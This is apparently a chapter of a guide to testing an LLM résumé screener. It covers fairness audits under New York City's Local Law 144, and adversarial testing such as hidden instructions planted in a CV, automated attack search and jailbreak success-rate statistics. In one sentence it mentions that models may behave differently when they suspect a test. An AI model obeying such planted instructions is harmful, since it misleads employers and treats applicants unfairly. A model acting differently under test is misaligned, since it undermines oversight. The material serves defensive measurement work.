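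If the screener also writes summaries for recruiters, testers need to compare those across groups too. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million résumé summaries by four LLMs. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in the most extreme summaries. An average over all summaries could hide this, so testers should also compare the warmest and harshest few per cent.

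A paired test cannot replace the comparison of real groups. If the screener penalises career breaks, it will give Emily and Ryan the same low score when both have taken one, so it will pass the test. Real women will still lose more interviews than men because they are more likely to have taken a break.

### Correcting the tool and testing it again

The best correction removes the cause. If recruiters wrongly marked people down for career breaks, the employer should correct the labels, rewrite the instructions to the LLM and have the supplier retrain any part that learned from the wrong labels. This is also the easiest correction to defend, since the employer can justify it without mentioning sex.

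Deleting names from applications helps only if nothing else reveals the group. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network, and the LLMs they tested still favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. They also found that instructions not to discriminate, though easy to add, failed once the prompt was made realistic.

They had more success by editing the model's internal calculations. An LLM represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then changed each list of numbers, v, as the model ran:

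new v = v − (v · u − m) × u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along u, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit therefore moves every applicant to m along u and leaves the rest of v unchanged. They did the same for gender. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one point. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point and a third model lost 3.7 points. An employer that rents access to an LLM over the internet can't make this edit because it has no access to the activations.

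Another method is to set a separate threshold for each group. Lowering the women's threshold until the tool advances 85% of qualified women would equalise the true positive rates on the test set. But the tool would then reject some men with the same scores as women it advances, and since 1991 American law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex. The employer could instead lower the threshold for everyone and check whether the gap narrows, though this would advance more unsuitable applications.

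Even a neutral-looking correction can cause legal trouble in the United States. New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because White candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled this unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats any change made to alter the racial balance as intentional discrimination. Under the EEOC's current guidelines, which may not remain in force, employers should look for equally valid methods with less adverse impact. An employer facing both positions should get legal advice, make any corrections before using the tool on real applicants, and record the job-related reason for each correction.

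After a correction, testers repeat the accuracy test and all the group comparisons on fresh applications, because reducing one gap between groups can create another. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the most flattering figures. The same kind of selection can happen by accident. If the supplier tries six corrected versions and the employer keeps the one with the highest impact ratio, part of the improvement will be luck, so that version needs a final test on applications that weren't used to choose it.

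## Judging a bias audit done by someone else

An employer choosing a screening tool often can't run its own fairness tests before signing the contract, so it has to decide how much to rely on a bias audit from the vendor. A regulator that receives the audit has to make the same decision. New York City has required employers to publish such audits since July 2023, so researchers have been able to study them.

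### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants for a job in the city unless the tool has had an audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor uses each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.

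The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. The auditor must state how many people the figures leave out because their sex or race is unknown. The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer then posts a summary on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the date it began using the tool.

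Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing score for bias audits. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer doesn't have to take any specific action if the results suggest a disparate impact, although discrimination law still applies. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. A vendor's claim that its product is compliant therefore means only that someone did the calculations.

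### What the required figures leave out

Impact ratios don't measure whether a tool selects qualified applicants. One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected to the draft rules for this reason, arguing that an audit must also consider whether the scores are valid. The objection is sound, since a tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1. An audit of the invented screener would report the women's impact ratio of 0.79, but not that the tool rejected a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men.

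The scoring rate can also hide disparities in who gets selected, because employers rarely set their threshold at the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and they are 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 7% ÷ 13%, or 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report gaps across the whole range of scores.

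The rules don't specify what the auditor should examine either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that an audit could cover the tool alone or the entire decision process around it. If recruiters sometimes advance applicants the tool rejected, the two approaches could give different ratios.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They knew of no central register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had overwritten an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving copies. They found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

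At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations), many of them for small groups. Some will fall below 0.8 by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. In a made-up example in the city's rules, a tool advances seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would have raised it to 0.90. A buyer who sees a low ratio should check the counts behind it before drawing a conclusion.

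No impact ratio can exceed 1 under the city's definition, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, usually because the auditor had compared the groups with a group that didn't have the highest rate. Two of the tools, which checked for plagiarism and analysed images, selected people for an unfavourable outcome, so a low ratio was better for the group.

Some vendors and auditors made claims that their figures couldn't support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't seem to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when sex or race was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything.

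### Whose applicants the figures describe

Auditors normally have to use historical data, records of how the tool treated real applicants. They may use test data instead if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP has set no standard for significance or for test data. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used.

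In some cases the test data had little to do with the tool. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with enough of them every group's ratio is close to 1, whatever the tool would do with real CVs. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Historical data can mislead too, because vendors may pool records from many employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The audit it posts may therefore contain little or no data about its own applicants, and readers often can't tell how much.

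Suppose the invented screener's vendor pools the employer's 2,000 applications with 98,000 from other companies. Half of those 98,000 came from men and half from women, and the tool advanced 50% of the men and 49% of the women. The impact ratio for women in the whole pool is 0.98, even though the employer's own ratio is 0.79, because the employer's applications make up only 2% of the data.

Gerchick and colleagues also found identical figures in different employers' audits. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results seemed to come from the same analyses. Pooling could explain this without anyone having broken the rules. But a buyer who reads four such audits that agree may have seen only one set of evidence.

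It is often just as hard to tell what the auditor tested. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits, and they couldn't find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86%. Where they had reports for both 2023 and 2024, the lack of version numbers made it difficult to tell whether the tool had changed. The city requires a new audit every year but not after every change, so an 11-month-old audit can still be legally valid after the vendor has replaced the LLM.

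### Allowing for missing sex and race data

In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants. Several audits had more applicants with missing data than with known data. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have had. Suppose a group has n known members, of whom the tool advanced s, and x other applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all x belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

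lowest rate = s ÷ (n + x)

highest rate = (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants and highest if it advanced them all. Dividing these two rates by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives the lower and upper limits of the impact ratio.

Suppose the screener also assessed 200 applicants of unknown sex. It advanced 286 of the 800 known women. If all 200 were women and the screener rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 286 ÷ 1,000, or 28.6%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 486 ÷ 1,000, or 48.6%. Dividing by the men's rate of 45.3% gives an impact ratio between 0.63 and 1.07, compared with the reported 0.79. Women could therefore be doing much worse than reported, or men could be the group selected less often.

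Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios for which the researchers could calculate limits had a lower limit below 0.8. That figure allows for everyone with missing data belonging to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. When they instead divided the applicants with missing data among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. By that method, 80 of the screener's 200 unknown applicants would be women, and the women's ratio would lie between 0.72 and 0.92. The researchers doubted, however, that applicants with missing data resemble the rest. The two percentages show how often a low ratio remains possible under a cautious assumption and a more generous one, not how many tools have a low ratio.

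A buyer can work out the lower limit from the published summary:

lowest possible ratio = reported ratio × n ÷ (n + x)

A few unknown applicants can therefore substantially reduce the lower limit of a small group's ratio. If a group has 40 known members and a reported ratio of 0.95, eight unknown applicants are enough to bring that limit below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report selection rates for people whose sex or race is unknown. If the screener advanced 80 of the 200, the possible range narrows to between 0.64 and 1.01. The lower limit hardly moves, because the 80 could all be men and the 120 rejected applicants could all be women. More complete records would help far more. Auditors can't estimate the missing details in these audits, because DCWP bars them from using inferred data.

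### Why a missing audit proves little

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits late in 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product when only one is covered, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might think its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding an audit it already has. Wright and colleagues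 call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Published audits probably give too favourable a picture. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they collected were below 0.8. (The 53% reported by Gerchick and colleagues is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, in a larger and later collection.) Auditors told researchers on a companion study that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These are auditors' impressions, and nobody has counted the unpublished audits, but employers have a reason to hold back bad results. The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while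 a discrimination lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence could cost much more.

### The auditors' side

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 17 people working with the law. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. It puts the duty on employers, but vendors often control the data. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles", and others said non-disclosure agreements had kept them from data they needed. Some employers had never recorded sex or ethnicity, and a few took this to mean they couldn't be biased. One client with no data on gender assumed half its applicants were women. Auditors also said colleagues in the field still guessed people's race or sex from their names, despite the ban on doing so.

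Employers also had reason to be confused. Several auditors said the law was too vague about which tools it covered. One said the first hurdle was often a client asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. The city also changed the basis of the scoring rate from the average to the median partway through, which caused delays and extra work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), writing from an audit firm that built software for these audits, also list data requirements and data reliability among the main difficulties.

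An incomplete audit may therefore be the best an honest auditor could do, but loose rules also make it easier to cheat. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the guidance has almost nothing on choosing which records to include, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick ones that gave "stellar results".

### How independent the auditor is

Under the DCWP rules, auditors can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. Even so, Groves and colleagues report that some employers had another of their own departments do early audits. The rules allow the vendor to commission the audit, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

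Many of the auditors interviewed already had a relationship with the client. Several also sold advice on data management or the responsible use of AI, and two said this work paid better than the audits. One auditor argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others thought auditors should give no advice, and two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

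Working more closely with the vendor may well get the auditor better data, but it also gives the auditor more to lose from an unwelcome result. A buyer can't tell from the audit alone whether this affected the findings, and should ask what else the auditor sells to the vendor.

### How closely the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review. City officials had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's reviewers found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the right department.

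Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 potential violations concerned issues such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and the data. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

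DLA Piper advises employers on the law, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Both firms stand to gain if employers worry about enforcement. But both give the same counts, which suggest that a buyer shouldn't be reassured because a regulator has said nothing about an audit.

### Questions to ask about any audit

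These questions apply to a vendor's audit anywhere, whether or not a law required it.

- Whose data did the auditor use? Ask how many applicants came from each employer and each type of job, and when they applied. If the auditor used test data, ask how it was made. If the scores themselves were invented, ignore the results.
- Which version did the auditor test? Compare the model, prompts and settings with those in the contract, and ask what has changed since.
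- Which decision threshold did the auditor use? Ask for the number of people in each group who would advance at the threshold you plan to use.
- How much data is missing? Ask how many applicants had no recorded sex or race and how many of them the tool advanced, then calculate the limits.
- Who chose and paid the auditor? Ask what else the auditor sells to the vendor, and whether the vendor has commissioned other audits that it hasn't published.

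If the vendor can't say whose data, which version or which threshold the auditor used, the buyer can ask to run its own past applications through the current version, at its own threshold, before signing.

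## Adversarial testing: measuring resistance to deliberate attack

Accuracy and fairness tests use applications from people who weren't trying to fool the screener. Adversarial testers assume that somebody will try. An attacker looks for an application that fools the screener, and can then reuse it or sell it. The attacker may need only one weakness, even one that affects so few applications, say one in 10,000, that it would hardly show in an accuracy test.

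The main result is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate means little unless the testers also report who the attacker was, what the attacker knew and how many attempts were made.

### Writing the threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current taxonomy of attacks, which sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system give a particular wrong output (an integrity violation), stop other people from using it (an availability breakdown) or extract private information (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker gets round restrictions on harmful uses.

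A threat model for the invented screener might begin like this:

| Attacker | Goal | What they can reach | What they know | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | An interview | Their own CV and form | That software reads the CV | A few |
| CV-writing service | A template it can sell | Thousands of customers' CVs | Which templates have led to interviews | Thousands |
| Recruiter | An interview for a friend | CVs, job descriptions | The instructions and threshold | Dozens |
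| Saboteur | A halt to recruitment | The application website | Very little | Until somebody blocks them |

The CV-writing service gets far more tries than any applicant because it can compare results across customers and drop the templates that fail. It is easy to overlook because each customer applies only once or twice.

Zhou also counts curious users and harmless queries that happen to resemble attacks. For example, a filter might block a security specialist's CV because it describes research on tricking LLMs. The testers need innocent applications like this one to measure how often the defences reject honest people.

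Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. They consider black-box attacks the most practical. The employer should still show its testers the screener's instructions, because recruiters change jobs and instructions leak. Failed attacks are better evidence of the screener's resistance if the testers had read the instructions.

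### Listing what an attacker can reach

The testers then trace every route by which somebody else's material gets into the system. The screener has four:

- **Inputs.** Applicants control their CV's visible text, hidden text, file name and document properties. The testers need to check which of these the file converter passes to the LLM.
- **Retrieved documents.** The screener fetches the job description from the company intranet, so anyone who can edit that page can influence every decision about the job.
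- **Tools.** The screener can send rejection letters. If it could also search other applicants' files, a successful attacker might get at those too.
- **Training data.** If the supplier retrains the product on employers' past decisions, a dishonest recruiter could poison the data with misleading examples.

How an attack reaches a model can matter more than which model it is. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The coding result would not have helped a buyer who planned to let the model use a screen.

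### Small changes that fool a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "stop sign" and "speed limit sign". In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, often without a person noticing the change. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs.

To measure resistance, testers first fix the largest change the attacker may make, usually written ε (epsilon). For an image, ε might be eight steps of brightness per pixel on a scale of 256. Then:

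accuracy under attack = share of cases that the classifier gets right for every change no larger than ε

Suppose the invented employer adds a classifier that checks photographs of driving licences. It classifies 960 of 1,000 unaltered photographs correctly, so its accuracy is 96%. The testers then search for a change to each of those 960 that makes the classifier wrong, and they find one for 410. The remaining 550 put its accuracy under attack at 55% at most, because the testers can't try every possible change and a better search might fool the classifier on more photographs.

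In the 2010s, researchers published many defences for image classifiers that kept accuracy high under attack, but they had tested them with attacks designed for undefended classifiers. Some defences disrupted the calculation those attacks used to find image changes that cause errors, but the classifiers were still vulnerable to such changes. Many of the defences failed when other researchers tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind.

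Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs like those behind much of modern cryptography. Developers adopt defences mostly because they seem to work, so a system that passed its tests can still fail against a new kind of attack.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions for an LLM into material that the LLM will process. The hidden line in a CV asking for full marks is an example. The LLM processes that line along with the employer's instructions and has no fully reliable way to tell which to follow. Vassilev and colleagues call the CV attack indirect, because the attacker plants the text in a document instead of typing it to the LLM.

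The testers can measure the screener's resistance by taking 300 unqualified applications it has rejected, adding a hidden instruction to a copy of each, and running both versions. The unaltered versions show how many borderline applications would advance on a second run anyway. If 21 altered and six unaltered applications advance, the instruction probably accounts for about 15 of the 300, or 5%, rather than the 7% the testers would have reported without the unaltered versions.

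Testers should also record the scores. An instruction that raises every score by ten points but gets no one over the threshold would have a success rate of zero, but the employer would want to know about it before lowering the threshold.

### Fixed attacks, automated search or human testers

A fixed attack set is a collection of known attacks that testers run against each system. It is repeatable, takes few resources to run and lets testers compare products, but it goes out of date. In its July 2026 system card, a report on how it tested Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it dropped one such set because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The company also warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security", and cites research by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection.

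Fixed attack sets can also make comparisons unfair. The security firm Gray Swan builds one from attacks submitted to its public competitions. Models that were targets in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting set, because contestants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore left those models out of the comparison in its September 2026 system card. A buyer comparing two products should ask which models the attacks were written for.

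In automated search, a program tries an attack, examines the response and adjusts its next attempt. It can make thousands of attempts and adapt to a particular defence. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained a model to attack its other models so that it could find and fix weaknesses before wide release. OpenAI said it did this because existing red-teaming methods could not keep pace with its models, and because those models had already mastered the common robustness tests.

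Human testers cost the most per attempt, but they are also the most likely to notice a weakness nobody has listed, such as that an applicant can edit a CV after the filter has checked it. For the screener, the team could first run a fixed set of known attacks to avoid paying experts to find well-known weaknesses. It could then use automated search on the hidden-text route and give two people who know the defences a week to try everything else.

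### Defining success

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers counted successes in the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. One study reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method on 31%. But the 89% was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

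Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older open model, Llama 2 7B, without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, with a setting that made the answers vary widely, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges of success, so the five-point difference is uncertain. Even so, repeated attempts could explain much of the success that seemed to come from the jailbreak method.

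The test cases need checking as well. Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was meant to test. A model that answered the other nine would have looked unsafe for giving mostly acceptable answers.

If an LLM judges whether each attack worked, its mistakes distort the measured success rate. The distortion can be large when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but also labels 3% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 3.9% (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.03), and about three-quarters of the reported successes will be false. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate overall on two systems and still make one look more vulnerable, because it makes different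 kinds of mistake on each. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates for each attack method as well as each system.

The screener's testers don't need a judge for most attacks, because they define success as an unqualified application crossing the threshold, which a program can check.

### Setting the number of attempts

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the testers can only rule out rates above 1%. A quick approximation is:

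highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of attempts without a success

If 30 attempted attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 10%, and after 3,000 failures it could still be about 0.1%. These estimates apply only to attacks like the ones tried. If every attempt hid instructions in white text, the results don't measure resistance to instructions hidden in a file name.

A 1% rate may sound acceptable, but attackers can try again. With k independent attempts:

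chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding within five attempts and a 63% chance within 100. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance, the testers would need to make about 5,800 attempts without a success. The employer could get a similar benefit with less effort by limiting each person to five applications a year, although this wouldn't stop the CV-writing service.

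Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives late-2025 attack success rates for that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the rate would have risen from 4.7% to 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work on half of all tasks and succeed 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of tasks, instead of the 63% the formula predicts. The formula therefore overstates the danger when a system's weaknesses are concentrated in a few tasks. It can understate the danger when the attacker learns from each failure. Testers should make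 repeated attempts on each task and report the results after one, ten and 100, rather than extrapolating from the first.

### One model under different attacks

Anthropic's two system cards show how much the result for a single model, Claude Opus 5, depends on the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results from Gray Swan's fixed set, which then had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. By September, the set had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%.

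Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that searches for attacks automatically. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then let it make 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. In a separate test, Opus 5 used a web browser and faced ten attack attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table shows the results for Opus 5 when it reasoned before answering. The safeguards include probes that check incoming material for injected instructions and, in the browser test, a program that blocks dangerous actions.

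| Test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, September, stronger version of Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Browser, July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

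In the first row, fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeded, but Shade broke almost a third of the scenarios at least once. The share of attempts is more relevant when an attacker gets only one try, and the share of scenarios when the attacker can try repeatedly.

The rise between July and September probably has a lot to do with another safety measure. The September tests included classifiers that detect requests related to hacking and can pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model answered 57% of the coding requests sent to Opus 5, and in July it had been far easier to attack. The safeguard against hacking seems to have made prompt injection easier, and testers would have missed this if they had examined only the new model.

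The stronger version of Shade had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and it broke every scenario. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model because the program had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact task, and repeated attempts may get them caught. The 91% figure therefore doesn't predict what would happen in use, but it does show that the 2.68% figure measured one attacker's skill as much as the model's resistance.

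The zero in the last row also has limits. Attempts at the same scenario resemble one another, so counting the 129 scenarios is safer than counting the 1,290 attempts. By the rule for clean results, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be breakable within ten attempts. Anthropic explained in September that attackers had first developed its browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so attackers working directly on Opus 5 and its safeguards might do better.

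### Recording, fixing and retesting

Testers should save the exact input and output of every attempt, along with the system's version and all its settings. These records make it possible to find and correct mistakes in how runs are labeled. For example, Gray Swan discovered that some runs in Anthropic's earlier system cards were labeled as the model answering without reasoning first, when the models had in fact been reasoning because a default setting had changed.

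A result for the screener might read (invented data): "Two testers who had read the instructions and knew how the filter worked made 20 attempts on each of 60 unqualified applications. Nine of the 1,200 attempts got an application over the threshold, and four of the 60 applications advanced at least once." A reader can calculate that 0.75% of attempts and 6.7% of applications succeeded, and can see that the testers knew more than most applicants would. The summary "The tool blocked 99% of attacks" would omit the number of attempts, the success rate per application and what the testers knew.

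After a fix, the testers first repeat the attacks that worked. They then tell a tester exactly what has changed and ask for a way round it. If the supplier adds a filter for white text, for example, the tester might try very small text or text behind a photograph. Repeating only the old attacks would confirm only that the filter recognises white text. The testers also run the innocent applications through the filter, repeat the accuracy and fairness tests, and add the successful attacks to the regression suite.

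### Can such tests show that a system is safe?

Adversarial testing can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, since a failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't find one. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on that model succeeded in 129 scenarios, but also cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI's caution seems justified, since the stronger version of Shade broke all 40 coding scenarios.

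Adversarial tests can help an employer decide which weaknesses to deal with first, as their defenders argue, even if they don't prove that a system is safe. But rankings can change with the attacker. In tests without probes, the first version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. The stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. A buyer who relied on the first result might have chosen the wrong model.

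The tests are a more dependable guide to which permissions the system should have. Once testers have shown that an attacker can sometimes control the LLM's output, the employer can ask how much harm that output could do. If the screener can only return a score, a successful attack gets an unqualified applicant a few minutes of a recruiter's time. If it can also search other people's applications and send emails, the same attack could expose thousands of home addresses. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user.

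The employer can therefore remove the search function from the screener and let it send only a standard letter to the address on the form. These limits work even if the LLM follows every instruction from the attacker, so they don't depend on the testers having found every attack. The testers should still check that the limits hold, for example by replacing the LLM with a program that always requests forbidden actions.

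### Typing errors and poor scans

Inputs can also be difficult by accident. Applicants misspell words, photograph forms in bad light and upload pages upside down. Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental failures out of their taxonomy. Because nobody is searching for the worst case in these failures, the relevant measure is the average result on realistic errors, which testers can estimate with ordinary sampling and confidence intervals.

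The testers first measure how common each problem is, perhaps by counting the typing errors in 200 real applications. They then take labelled applications that the screener has already processed, add errors at that rate and at twice that rate, and run them through the screener again. For scans, they print some applications, scan them at low resolution or at a slight angle, and upload the results. This is a form of metamorphic testing, so the applications don't need new labels as long as a person could still read them.

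Suppose 500 applications give these results (invented data):

| Version | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 426 | 85.2% |
| Typing errors at the usual rate | 421 | 84.2% |
| Poor scan | 356 | 71.2% |

If 2% of applications arrive as poor scans, they lower overall accuracy by only about 0.3 points (0.02 × 14). For the people who send them, though, the risk of a wrong decision almost doubles, from 14.8% to 28.8%. The employer could send every hard-to-read scan to a recruiter, so recruiters would review an extra 1,000 of the 50,000 applications each year.

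Accidental errors are more common in some groups than in others. People with dyslexia and people writing in a second language may make more typing errors, and applicants without a computer are more likely to send a scan. Where the law allows, testers should therefore compare how many decisions change in each group, using each group's own error rate.

Misspellings can be used to test the effect of either carelessness or deliberate attack. If testers misspell words at random and 2% of decisions change, that estimates the effect of carelessness. If they instead look for the misspelling that most raises each CV's score, they may be able to change many more decisions, and that result measures the effect of a deliberate attack.

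## Regression testing after a change

Accuracy, fairness and attack results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. If the supplier installs a new LLM in the hypothetical employer's screener, the old results no longer show how the screener behaves, even if the new LLM is better overall. The testers therefore run the regression suite on both versions.

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working product in the past year, 45% said that performance had dropped and the application needed rework, or that the company had gone back to the old model. For 70%, the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. Respondents gave their own accounts and weren't asked which parts they had reworked. Ben Kus,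 chief technology officer of the software company Box, gave Marshall one explanation: engineers tailor their software to the model they started with.

### What counts as a change

Zhou reruns the regression suite whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or the main document collection changes. For the screener, the list should include:

- the LLM
- the written instructions
- the method of finding and ranking documents
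- the documents themselves, such as a rewritten job description
- the filters and the file converter
- the settings, including the temperature and the decision threshold
- the supplier's servers and any update the supplier hasn't announced.

Adding even one instruction can make an AI system perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between steps. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained about the product, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

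### Freezing a suite and comparing versions

The procedure has five steps:

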